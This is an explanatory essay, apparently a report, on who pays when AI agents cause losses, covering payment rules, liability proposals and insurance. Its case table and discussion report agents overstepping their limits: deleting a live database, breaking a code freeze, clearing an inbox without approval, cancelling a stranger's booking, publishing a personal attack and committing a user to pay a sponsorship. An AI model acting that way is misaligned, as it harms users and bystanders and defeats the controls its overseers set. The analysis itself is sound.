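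If Mara had used this system, American Express could have blocked the $900 charge because she had approved only $100. Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at the company, gives the example of an agent that tries to buy Adidas trainers when the customer asked for white Nikes. Matching a brand or a price is easy, but it would be harder to judge whether a lamp suits a room, or whether the agent picked the more expensive shop because the agent's vendor earns a commission there.

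An agent that uses a token can still choose badly within the token's limits. Visa (2026) published a benchmark in November in which 22 models from 12 laboratories attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a laptop or a television. The models had to find out what the customer needed and buy nothing if no product was suitable. They failed 42.8% of the runs. According to CNBC, the agent bought a product that did not meet the customer's requirements in more than half of the failures, or more than a fifth of all runs. Visa sells controls for AI shopping and designed the tasks to be difficult, so these figures do not estimate how often agents make mistakes in ordinary shopping. But many of the unsuitable purchases could have satisfied a simple price limit.

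### Signed records of what the user approved

Other companies have developed shared protocols, technical rules that let agents, shops and payment services work together. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) names four that appeared within about a year: x402, AP2, ACP and MPP. They work at different layers of a payment, so a single purchase could involve more than one.

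Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, records what the user approved in a "mandate", with a digital signature that reveals any later change. The user can sign for a particular basket of goods when present, or sign conditions in advance for purchases made while they are away, such as one lamp for no more than $100. Mandates give banks and shops better evidence about a disputed purchase than a chat history that the vendor controls, but they do not determine which of them pays. x402, another payment protocol, is mostly used for cryptocurrency payments, which usually cannot be reversed through a chargeback.

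A mandate could help Mara legally as well as technically. The shop could rely on apparent authority only because it did not know about her limit. If the shop and the card issuer had both received a mandate limiting the agent to $100, neither could reasonably have believed she had approved $900. In the case of Edison's record company, by contrast, the limits on the agent were private. Even if a court treated the order as Mara's own, she could argue that the shop knew it was a mistake.

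The mandate would help less under Regulation E, because someone who gives another person access is liable when that person exceeds the authority given, even if the limit was clear. Mara could reasonably argue that a recorded limit gives the bank advance notice that larger transfers are not authorised. But the comment refers to notice that a person's transfers are no longer authorised, not to a limit on their size.

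Signed records can also hurt users, because someone who hurriedly approves "buy whatever I need for the house" has created good evidence against themselves. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* introduces a paper in which Meta and an industry coalition propose using such mandates and tokens to define an agent's authority. Meta sells a shopping agent, so it has an interest in rules that make users responsible for everything within a broad mandate.

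### American Express offers to pay for agents' errors

American Express has made the clearest promise about who pays. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges resulting from an agent's error. The company claimed to be the first among its peers to offer this, according to Payments Dive. An executive told This Week in Fintech that the company had launched the protection, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* described it as a future offering and promised full terms later.

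American Express's published terms apply to its own US credit cards. To qualify, the vendor must have registered the agent, American Express must have received the instructions the customer approved, and the purchase must depart from them. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the full charge and other reasonable costs, which might include Mara's $72 in postage. It may refuse a claim if the instructions were too subjective to check, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

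Digital Commerce 360 (2026) quotes an American Express executive, Gebb, as saying the company would back both the customer and the shop if the agent alone had made a mistake. This is better for the shop than a chargeback, which would take the money from a business that had done nothing wrong. It is unclear from the published terms whether American Express would then recover its money from the agent's vendor. If it doesn't, the liability cap still protects the vendor, which has less reason to improve the agent, although American Express could threaten to remove it from the register.

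The promise is voluntary, and American Express can change the terms or suspend agents' purchases at any time. It also does not protect someone who simply types a card number into OpenClaw. Still, its conditions are a good way to distinguish careful from careless delegation, because they require a clear instruction before the purchase and an attempt to reduce the loss afterwards.

### Banks that refuse agents

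Some card companies prefer to keep unrecognised agents out. *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase is blocking purchases by agents whose users have given them a card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Later that month, American Express warned customers that agents that log in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect.

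Refusing a card number as a precaution also stops purchases that the customer wanted. But a bank that cannot identify the agent cannot set a special spending limit for it. The refusal is easier to justify if the bank offers a safer alternative than if it only wants customers to use its own agent.

The payment company Stripe uses single-use virtual cards. These cards could keep an agent from spending more than the customer planned, but shops complain that card networks classify them as commercial cards, which cost more to accept.

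A virtual card might also complicate the customer's rights. Regulation Z's billing error rule for undelivered goods generally still applies when a customer's credit card pays a shop through a payment service, but only if the issuer extends credit for the whole purchase at the time of that purchase. If Mara charges $500 to her credit card to fill a wallet, and her agent spends the money over the next month, she may lose this protection for the agent's purchases.

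### Consent in Europe and the British rule for fraud

Under the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the customer has consented to it, as the law firm Ashurst explains. The customer and the payment provider can agree what form consent takes. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has similar rules, with a £35 limit.

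In London, Mara could argue that she had consented to one payment below a set amount, not to this one. Her bank could answer that she had consented to the agent's payments by approving the agent in the agreed way. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) points out that an agent turns a single instruction into a continuing mandate, and that companies need a better answer to what counts as consent. Mara's argument is stronger under the European wording than under Regulation E, but she could still lose.

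Regulators had given little help by mid-2026. Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit, and suggested that British regulators might borrow from their rule on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Under that rule, the victim's payment firm must usually reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and then recovers half from the firm that received the money.

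This rule shows that a legislature can protect people who approved a payment themselves. But the rule covers fraud, and its even split makes less sense for an agent's error. In a fraud, the receiving firm gave the criminal an account and may be able to spot suspicious transfers into it. When an agent orders ten lamps by mistake, the receiving firm serves an honest shop and has nothing to suspect. The agent's vendor is the company that could have prevented the mistake, but it bears none of the loss under the British rule. Freshfields warns that payment firms' total exposure could be large, because agents can make many payments very quickly.

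In June 2026, US Congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for what happens "when a payment goes off the rails" because of an agent (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

### Careful and careless customers

Banks have a good argument for leaving some losses with the customer. A bank does not choose the agent and usually cannot see what the customer told it to do. If customers could recover every bad purchase, some would stop setting limits, and a few would falsely blame the agent for things they regretted buying. All the bank's customers would bear the cost, including those who never use agents.

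However, the American rule about lent cards makes more sense for relatives than for software. If Mara's brother overspends with her card, she can demand the money from him, but she has no such claim against a program. She also knows her brother's habits, whereas she learns about the agent's reliability mainly from the company selling it. The rule should not treat trusting a product the same as trusting a family member.

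Certainty about who bears losses can also benefit the payment industry. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that the 1978 Act helped electronic payments grow because it gave consumers confidence and banks a clear framework. The association represents banks, which would welcome clarity that limited what they owe. But the history it cites also supports protecting customers, since the Act gave people a reason to trust a new way of paying by limiting how much they could lose to a thief.

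The cost of protecting users would depend on how often agents make mistakes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that Muse users who shop through the agent spend an average of $200 per order. If one order in fifty went wrong and returns recovered three-quarters of the money, a company that covered the rest would lose an average of $1 per order. If one order in five went wrong, it would lose $10. A company could easily absorb a loss of $1 per order, but a loss of $10 would probably make the service unprofitable or noticeably more expensive.

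American Express said in October that it had seen no rise in disputes over agents' purchases. This is encouraging but not very informative, because agents made only 0.4% of the world's online purchases, according to Bain & Company research cited by CNBC. Some customers may also have returned the goods or accepted the loss instead of disputing the charge.

IMDA's group listed sector-specific liability rules and simpler dispute resolution among the ideas worth studying for consumers. Payments are a good place to try both, because the amount lost is usually clear and banks already handle millions of small disputes. A customer who set a limit that the payment system could have enforced has a strong case for a refund when the agent exceeds it. The case is much weaker for someone who gave an agent an unrestricted card and asked for "something nice", even if the agent chose badly.

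## Dividing the loss: the cases compared and the rules proposed

Losses from an agent's payments are the easiest to divide, because the amount is clear and a recorded limit can show where the agent went wrong. Other losses are less clear, and in most of them more than one party could have prevented the harm.

Yao describes how two of the cases ended. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, told the organisers that he could not pay. They threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent, in a set-up like OpenClaw's, had published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog about its work, and had not read the post before it appeared.

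| Case | Access given | What went wrong | Who lost | Who could have prevented it | Who paid or would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Its code files, where the agent found a token | Deleted the live database | PocketOS and its rental customers | Railway, Cursor, PocketOS | PocketOS and its customers; Railway bore the cost of recovery |
| Replit | The live database | Broke a code freeze | Jason Lemkin | Replit | Lemkin, less a promised refund |
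| Summer Yue's inbox | Her email | Cleared out mail without approval | Yue | OpenClaw's developers, Yue | Yue |
| Melbourne gym | Permission to book classes | Cancelled a stranger's place | The stranger | The booking company, OpenClaw's developers, perhaps Bird | The stranger |
| Davos sponsorship | Freedom to contact people | Agreed to pay 24,000 francs | Heyneman | The vendor, Heyneman | Heyneman, nearly €4,000 |
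| Attack on a maintainer | Freedom to submit code and blog | Published a personal attack | The maintainer | The operator, the agent's developers | No reported payment |
| Quoine | Customers' trading accounts | Bought Ether at about 250 times the market price | The customers, then Quoine | Quoine | Quoine |
| Air Canada | None; the chatbot only gave information | Misstated the fare rules | Jake Moffatt | Air Canada | Air Canada |
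| Tesla | Steering and speed | Ran a stop sign | Two bystanders | The driver, Tesla | Driver 67%, Tesla 33%, with an appeal pending |
| CrowdStrike | Deep access to Delta's computers | A faulty update crashed them | Delta and its passengers | CrowdStrike | Mostly Delta, unless it proves gross negligence |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Users' shopping accounts | Entered a shop that had banned it | Amazon, by its own account | Perplexity | Undecided |

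In the first six cases, which all involve AI agents, the user or a stranger bore nearly all of the loss. Suppliers promised a refund and did some recovery work, but no court ordered them to. Air Canada, Quoine and Tesla lost in court, though Tesla has appealed. Each ran the whole system that went wrong, so the court did not have to divide the loss among a vendor, a model provider and a platform.

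The companies that could most easily have taken precautions did not pay the most. Railway and the gym's booking company had each built the right protection for one action but had not applied it to a closely related one.

The size of the loss also depended heavily on whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. Replit's and Railway's customers got their data back, but nobody could restore the stranger's place at the gym or make people forget an attack they had read.

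These cases reached the press or a court, which most small losses never do. Quiet refunds go unreported, so suppliers may be somewhat more generous than the table suggests.

### What each precaution is worth

An invented example shows why it matters who bears the loss. A design studio lets an AI agent manage its files on a cloud host. The agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying work worth $100,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. The studio could halve that loss by paying someone $3,000 a year to monitor the agent. The agent's vendor could cut it by 80% by adding a confirmation step, at a cost of $50 a year per customer. The host could cut it by 90% by delaying deletions, at a cost of $20.

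| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Studio monitors | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Vendor adds confirmation | $50 | $400 | $450 |
| Host delays deletion | $20 | $200 | $220 |
| Confirmation and delay | $70 | $40 | $110 |
| All three | $3,070 | $20 | $3,090 |

The host is the cheapest cost avoider, but the vendor's confirmation step is also worth adding. The host's delay alone leaves a tenth of the losses, or $200. If the two precautions work independently, the confirmation step reduces that to a fifth, or $40, so adding it costs $50 and saves $160.

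Even if the studio had to bear every loss, it would not monitor the agent, because monitoring would cost $3,000 and save only $1,000. It cannot build the other two precautions itself. It could look for a safer vendor or host, but customers usually can't tell which ones are safer.

If the vendor bore every loss, it would add the confirmation step. It would also pay the host $20 for a delay that saved it $360, but its customers may use hundreds of hosts, and it has no contract with them. If the host bore every loss, it would add the delay, and the vendor would have no financial reason to do anything.

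*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the same point from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents. When several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that the rule doesn't hold liable is likely to do too little to prevent it. In the book's example, a supervisor who approves an agent's last step gets the blame, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not. Yue was in a similar position to the supervisor, because her agent's memory summary had left out her instruction to wait.

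Nobody has to bear the whole loss for both companies to take precautions. Once the host delays deletions, the vendor will add its $50 step as long as it bears more than 31% of the losses, because the step saves $160 in total. The host needs to bear only about 6%. A split of 40% to the vendor, 10% to the host and 50% to the studio would produce both precautions and cut the studio's expected loss from $2,000 to $20. Negligence law can produce the same precautions if courts make each company pay when it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The studio would then bear the remaining $40.

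Suppose the studio's staff grow careless because they know somebody else will pay. They approve every request without reading it, so the vendor's confirmation step now stops only 20% of losses. With the delay in place, the expected loss rises from $40 to $160. The confirmation step now costs $50 and saves only $40, so it is no longer worthwhile. Staff who ignore approval requests may also ignore the host's warning about a pending deletion, and then both precautions would fail.

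That is a reason to leave users with part of their own losses, or to pay them less if they approved a deletion without reading what they were approving, but not to pay strangers less, since strangers have nothing to approve.

### The user pays as principal

The simplest proposal treats an AI agent like an employee of whoever deploys it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company should be liable for its software just as it would be for a person who wrote its summaries or signed its contracts. Otherwise, companies could replace writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper systems and also avoid liability for mistakes.

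This argument is convincing when the agent harms an outsider. The gym member could claim from Bird without having to prove that Bird was careless or to identify which company's software had failed. The rule would also close the gap in vicarious liability that Ayres and Balkin object to.

It is less clear who "deploys" a consumer's agent. Mara starts hers and gives it a task, but the vendor designs it and may run it. Schneier's examples mostly concern businesses. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. Schneier also asks whether Visa will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer does not want. That question suggests that a consumer should not always pay.

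This rule is hardest to justify in Lemkin's case. He had forbidden any change to his project, yet as principal he would bear the loss of the database. Replit supplied both the agent and the database but would owe him nothing unless he had some other claim.

Li, an actuary at an insurance company, considers it beyond serious dispute in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are tools and that their owners are responsible for what they do. This is a reasonable summary of what third parties can expect, but it does not settle whether the owner can then recover the money from the vendor.

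### The vendor pays first

Under a vendor-pays-first rule, the victim claims from one company, which then seeks contribution from the others. Members of IMDA's group discussed choosing a first payer this way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes a similar rule, joint and several liability for developers and deployers, which would let a victim collect the whole loss from either.

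The paper supports this with an experiment in which about a third of mock jurors blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario. Software cannot pay damages, so its share of the blame has to go to somebody else, and some of it went to the victim or the user. The paper puts this leakage at 73% in absolute terms, but at 27% after proportional rescaling, which accounts for everyone's share having to grow once the software's share is removed.

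When blame shifts to the user, the victim may recover less, because users usually have less money than companies. The bystanders in the Tesla case faced this problem when the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver. If the victim could collect the full amount from the vendor, the vendor would bear the risk that the user can't pay.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, also expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability when a system is not capable enough for its task or pursues something other than what the user wanted. Users would share the liability if they knew, or should have known, the system's limits and used it in an unreasonably dangerous way. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. They also predict that failures from lack of ability will become less common as models improve, while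 the harm from systems with the wrong goals may grow. If so, developers and providers would bear more liability under this rule over time.

Making a supplier pay does not automatically make its product safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells model access to other companies. In one version, making the provider liable for accidents changes nobody's safety investment or profits, because the provider charges its customers more. That result depends on simplifying assumptions, including fees per token (the small units of text that models process) and costs that rise in proportion to output. It still points to a weakness in the proposal, which is that higher fees can fund compensation but encourage safety only if a company that prevents accidents pays less.

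PocketOS is a difficult case because Railway could have taken the cheapest precaution, which was to delay deletions. If Cursor paid first, it would want much of the money back from Railway. But Cursor could normally claim contribution only if Railway was also liable to PocketOS, and Railway's contract with PocketOS might limit that liability. Cursor could then be left paying Railway's share, and Railway would have less reason to delay deletions. The rule would work as intended only if contribution claims could override such contractual limits.

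The gym case is harder still, since OpenClaw is free and may have no company behind it that can pay. *Blaming the Machine* acknowledges that joint liability could slow small developers, but argues that the incentive to prevent and insure against harm justifies that risk. This is reasonable for a small company with customers, but does little for a volunteer project or a stranger harmed by one.

### Responsibility follows control

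*Delegation Rights* would make each party responsible for the risks it is best placed to prevent, monitor or control. The rule is part of a larger scheme for deciding which agents a platform must admit. An agent could get a certificate by meeting requirements such as explicit permission from the user, reliable logs, limits on how fast it acts and a way for the user to stop it. A platform could not refuse a certified agent just because it was software, but could exclude an uncertified one and suspend any agent that broke the rules.

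| Party | What it would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Acting outside the task, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance, ignoring a user who withdraws permission |
| Platform | Unfairly excluding certified agents, careless authentication or interface security |
| User | Knowingly choosing a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent review, conflicts of interest, failing to update standards after learning of a risk |

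Permission would be specific to a task, so an agent allowed to compare products could not buy one. Vendors of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside for claims, before getting a certificate.

The main advantage is that each company would be liable for failing to take its own precautions. In the invented example, the vendor would be liable for the missing confirmation step, and the host might be liable for its unsafe deletion system. At the gym, the booking company would be liable for its missing identity check, and whoever counted as the agent's vendor would be liable for the cancellation. Certification could also help with Amazon's complaint about Perplexity, because a certified agent would have to disclose that it was software when that mattered to the platform.

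A platform could certify agents itself, since it knows its own systems best, but it may use safety as an excuse to keep out a competitor. A government would be more neutral but probably too slow. *Delegation Rights* leans towards independent auditors under public supervision, especially when the platform competes with the agents being certified.

The division of responsibility does not cover users who are merely careless. PocketOS controlled where it kept its token and how often it made backups, but it had not knowingly overridden a warning or given a fraudulent instruction. Nothing on the list would therefore make it responsible, even though the list is based on the principle of control. Even if a court added careless storage and missing backups to the list, PocketOS, Cursor and Railway would each have controlled part of the risk, and that principle would not determine what percentage of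 the loss each should bear.

*Operational Agency* (2026) offers some help in setting the percentages. It would judge users by what they knew, or could have known, about the system's tendencies, so a user who exploits a known danger would bear more of the loss, and one who defeats a good safeguard would bear even more. It would treat developers as knowing about any risk recorded in their own system's logs. In Alice's case, the agent had logged breaking in as a high-impact step, which would count against the vendor even if no human had read the log.

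### The rule depends on how user and agent worked together

Yao starts from the interaction between the user and the agent and would apply a different rule to each type.

| Interaction | Example | Legal comparison | Who mainly bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human controls each step | Using a text editor | An ordinary product | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| The human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved or controlled the harmful means |
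| The AI advises and the human acts | Lawyers file a brief with invented cases | Relying on a professional adviser | The developer if it hid the uncertainty, the human if they ignored a clear warning |
| The agent drifts to a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot begins encouraging self-harm | An employee's "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

A court would apply this to the harmful step, not to the whole incident. It would use the log to check whether the user had set a goal and whether a chain of smaller goals connected that goal to the harmful step. It would then check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent had done something high-risk without confirmation. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or have legal consequences.

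At Davos, the sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman into the event, so the agent had not adopted a new goal. But Heyneman had not chosen that means or had a chance to reject it. Yao would place the loss on the vendor and other companies that let the agent make the commitment without a spending limit or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the loss if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts or spend money.

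This approach helps because it replaces a vague dispute about what a model "decided" with a search for the point where its work departed from the user's plan. In the attack on the maintainer, for example, the operator had authorised blogging, the agent turned a rejected contribution into a personal attack, and the software let it publish without review. Responsibility could differ at each of these steps.

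Yao would also require vendors to build agents that confirm high-risk acts, show how uncertain their advice is, check during long tasks that they are still doing what the user wants, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If a vendor kept poor logs, a court could assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the vendor's case. That rule would have helped the gym member only if the defendant had controlled the logs, and the booking company probably had the best ones.

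The legal comparisons are weaker than the sorting. An independent contractor is a person or company that can be sued, but Yao transfers the contractor's liability to the developer, which never agreed to arrange a speaking slot at Davos. DeMott has also rejected the idea that a malfunctioning program can go on a frolic. Courts might accept Yao's results more easily if they were argued as ordinary claims for unsafe design.

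The independent-contractor comparison could also reward vague instructions. A user who explains exactly how to do a task has more control over the means, and so more potential liability, than one who just writes "sort it out". Kolt warns that companies could similarly reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. Yao partly avoids this problem by reducing the claims of users who knowingly give blanket authority, but many users are vague without thinking about authority.

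The Melbourne case would be especially hard to classify. If Bird asked about moving up the list before the agent cancelled the booking, the cancellation was a means to his goal. If the agent acted first, a court might find that it had drifted from booking classes to testing the gym's security. Bird's liability would then depend on which happened first, even though the stranger's loss is the same either way. The published accounts disagree about the order.

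### Which insurance covers an agent's mistake

A liability rule does little for a victim if the person who must pay has no money. Yao accepts this and leaves the problem to insurance and compensation funds. A business using agents may need insurance for its own losses and for claims by others, but ordinary policies divide those risks in ways that suit agents poorly.

| Policy | Agent loss it might cover | Likely gap |
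|---|---|---|
| General liability | An outsider's injury, damaged property or a defamation claim | Purely financial losses, and anything under a new AI exclusion |
| Cyber | A data leak, system recovery or interrupted business | No security incident, because the agent used access it had |
| Errors and omissions | A client's claim over faulty software or professional work | The business's own losses |
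| Specialist AI policy | Unapproved actions named in the policy | Price, limits and exclusions |

The law firm Fenwick explains that existing insurance policies used to cover AI losses without mentioning AI. A cyber policy could cover a data breach, and a technology errors and omissions policy could cover faulty software. Li gives the example of an agent that misreads an inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, which would be an errors and omissions claim.

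Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as an intrusion or an employee stealing data, but an agent can cause a loss without one. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the AI insurer Armilla, says the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of a credential. Lemkin's and Yue's losses fit that description. PocketOS might have a better claim under a cyber policy because it had not given the agent the token for that task, though this would depend on how the policy defined unauthorised access.

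### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent coverage" for AI risk that existing insurance policies do not mention. Silent coverage leaves customers unsure whether they are protected, and insurers, who do not charge for it, have started to remove it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026 for harm arising out of generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). CG 40 47 removes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

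According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. A language-model agent easily fits that definition, even if it causes damage by deleting something. Trout and colleagues point out that the wording does not distinguish between a program that only writes replies and one that also acts.

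The ISO exclusions could greatly affect claims like the maintainer's, because general liability policies usually treat defamation as personal and advertising injury. They would matter less to PocketOS's rental customers, which mostly lost bookings, because general liability insurance rarely covers purely financial loss.

An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 could do more harm to such claims. It is written for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, and reportedly excludes claims over almost any use or development of AI. A firm whose bookkeeping agent files a client's taxes wrongly would normally claim on its errors and omissions policy, but this exclusion could remove that cover.

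It is hard to know how many customers have lost cover. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators had approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers had filed, but insurers do not have to use an approved form. In an article Carrier Management republished in July 2026, one of the people who wrote the ISO exclusions said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A month later, Claims Journal reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions.

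Other insurers see the gap as a business opportunity. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, the policy can apply when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope or acts without required approval, and can cover the business's own losses and claims by others. One of Cowbell's examples is an agent that misreads the approval status of orders, and so pays suppliers twice and pays for cancelled orders.

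That matches the losses in the table much better than a policy against hackers does. But it is for businesses, so it would not help a consumer whose agent bought ten lamps, and a small firm would have to check which financial claims by outsiders it covers. Trout and colleagues found specialist policies with limits of up to $50 million, but describe them as expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow.

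### Can logs and certificates make the risk priceable?

An insurer needs to estimate how often an agent will cause a loss and how large the loss will be. Trout and colleagues give a simplified formula that multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once, and divides the result by one minus the profit margin.

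If those adjustments made no difference in the design studio's case and the insurer wanted a 20% margin, the studio's premium would be $2,500 a year without precautions and $50 with both confirmation and delay. An insurer that could verify the precautions could therefore reward them with a lower premium. Cyber insurers already offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

Logs could supply some of the missing information. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting prices based on what an agent did in each task, whose assets it could reach and how much the customer could lose. Each action is scored partly by how hard it is to reverse, so reading a file adds almost nothing to the expected claim, while deleting a customer's database may add a lot.

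They tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging everyone the same price for the same product produced an average error of about $17,700 per task, compared with $569 when the price also reflected the customer and the log. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, while some financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000. This supports the AI vendors' complaint that customers who pay the same subscription can have very different amounts to lose.

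The dollar figures are much less certain than they look, because insurers do not yet have a history of agent claims. Xu and colleagues also used real logs from coding agents, but had to assume what the failures would cost. Their risk score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score with that accuracy is somewhat useful for setting a price, but it is a weak basis for refusing a claim.

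They also conclude that insurers can price only agents with a defined role and limited permissions. An agent that pays approved invoices up to $500 produces many similar records, unlike a general-purpose agent that books classes on Monday and reorganises a company's servers on Tuesday. OpenClaw's users may therefore have the most trouble buying insurance for the freedom that makes the program useful.

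An insurer can learn from certification whether a vendor has approval steps, access limits and usable logs. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks for managing AI risk. Three require or recommend reliability tests without setting a passing score, while AIUC-1 requires agents to meet benchmarks in quarterly tests. Trout works for the company that sells AIUC-1, a link the report discloses, so other evidence would be useful before insurers rely on it. But the report is right that frequent tests are needed, because claims data can take a year or more to reach the people setting prices, and by then the agent may be running a different model.

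A certificate also cannot remove the risk of a shared failure. Three model providers hold more than 80% of the business market, so one bad update could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. That would protect insurers from a flood of claims, but it could leave an ordinary customer without cover when a model takes an action nobody asked for. The insurer and the customer would also have to establish whether the model or the product around it caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

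Some companies plan to both insure AI agents and control what they do. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can stop a deletion has more reason to offer cover than one that only learns of it from a claim. But it would also see much of its customers' private business, and might block useful work to avoid paying claims.

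The liability rule also affects who buys insurance and what the insurer can demand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers can improve safety only for harms their policyholders would have to pay for, and that they generally do so better under liability without fault. A vendor whose contract limits a customer's claim to $120 has little reason to insure against that customer's losses, so no insurer will press it to add a confirmation step to prevent them. If the customer buys insurance instead, the customer's insurer can demand backups and narrower tokens. It can also try to recover its payout from the vendor, but it would normally take over the customer's claim with the same $120 cap.
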